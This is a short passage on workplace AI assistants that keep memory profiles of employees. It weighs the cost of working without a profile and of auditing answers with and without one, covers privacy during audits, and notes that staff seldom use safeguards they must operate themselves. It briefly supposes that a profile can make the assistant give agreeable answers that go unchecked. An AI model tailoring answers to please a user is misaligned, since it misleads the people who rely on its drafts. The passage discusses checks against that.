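An employee who works without a profile has to explain her role, projects and preferred format repeatedly. She also risks mistakes that a correct note in the profile would have prevented. Asking the assistant for the opposing case doubles her reading, and she is least likely to ask when she is busy, which is also when she is most likely to accept a draft without checking it.

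An audit of 200 requests needs 600 answers and 400 comparisons. At three minutes each, the comparisons alone would take 20 hours. The audit can also intrude on privacy, because the auditor reads answers based on employees' profiles. Using volunteers or invented profiles would reduce that problem, though invented profiles would be less realistic. A temporary chat is the safer way to produce the version without a profile, because an owner who turns off Claude's memory for the whole organisation permanently deletes everyone's memories.

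Employees will probably make little use of safeguards they have to operate themselves. Xu and colleagues note that people seldom state even simple preferences to an assistant. Reviewing a list of inferences takes more work, and the benefit is less obvious. Someone whose profile produces agreeable answers has no particular reason to look at it. For large contracts, an employer could make it standard procedure to compare the assistant's answers with and without the profile, so that the check doesn't depend on the analyst suspecting her own assistant.
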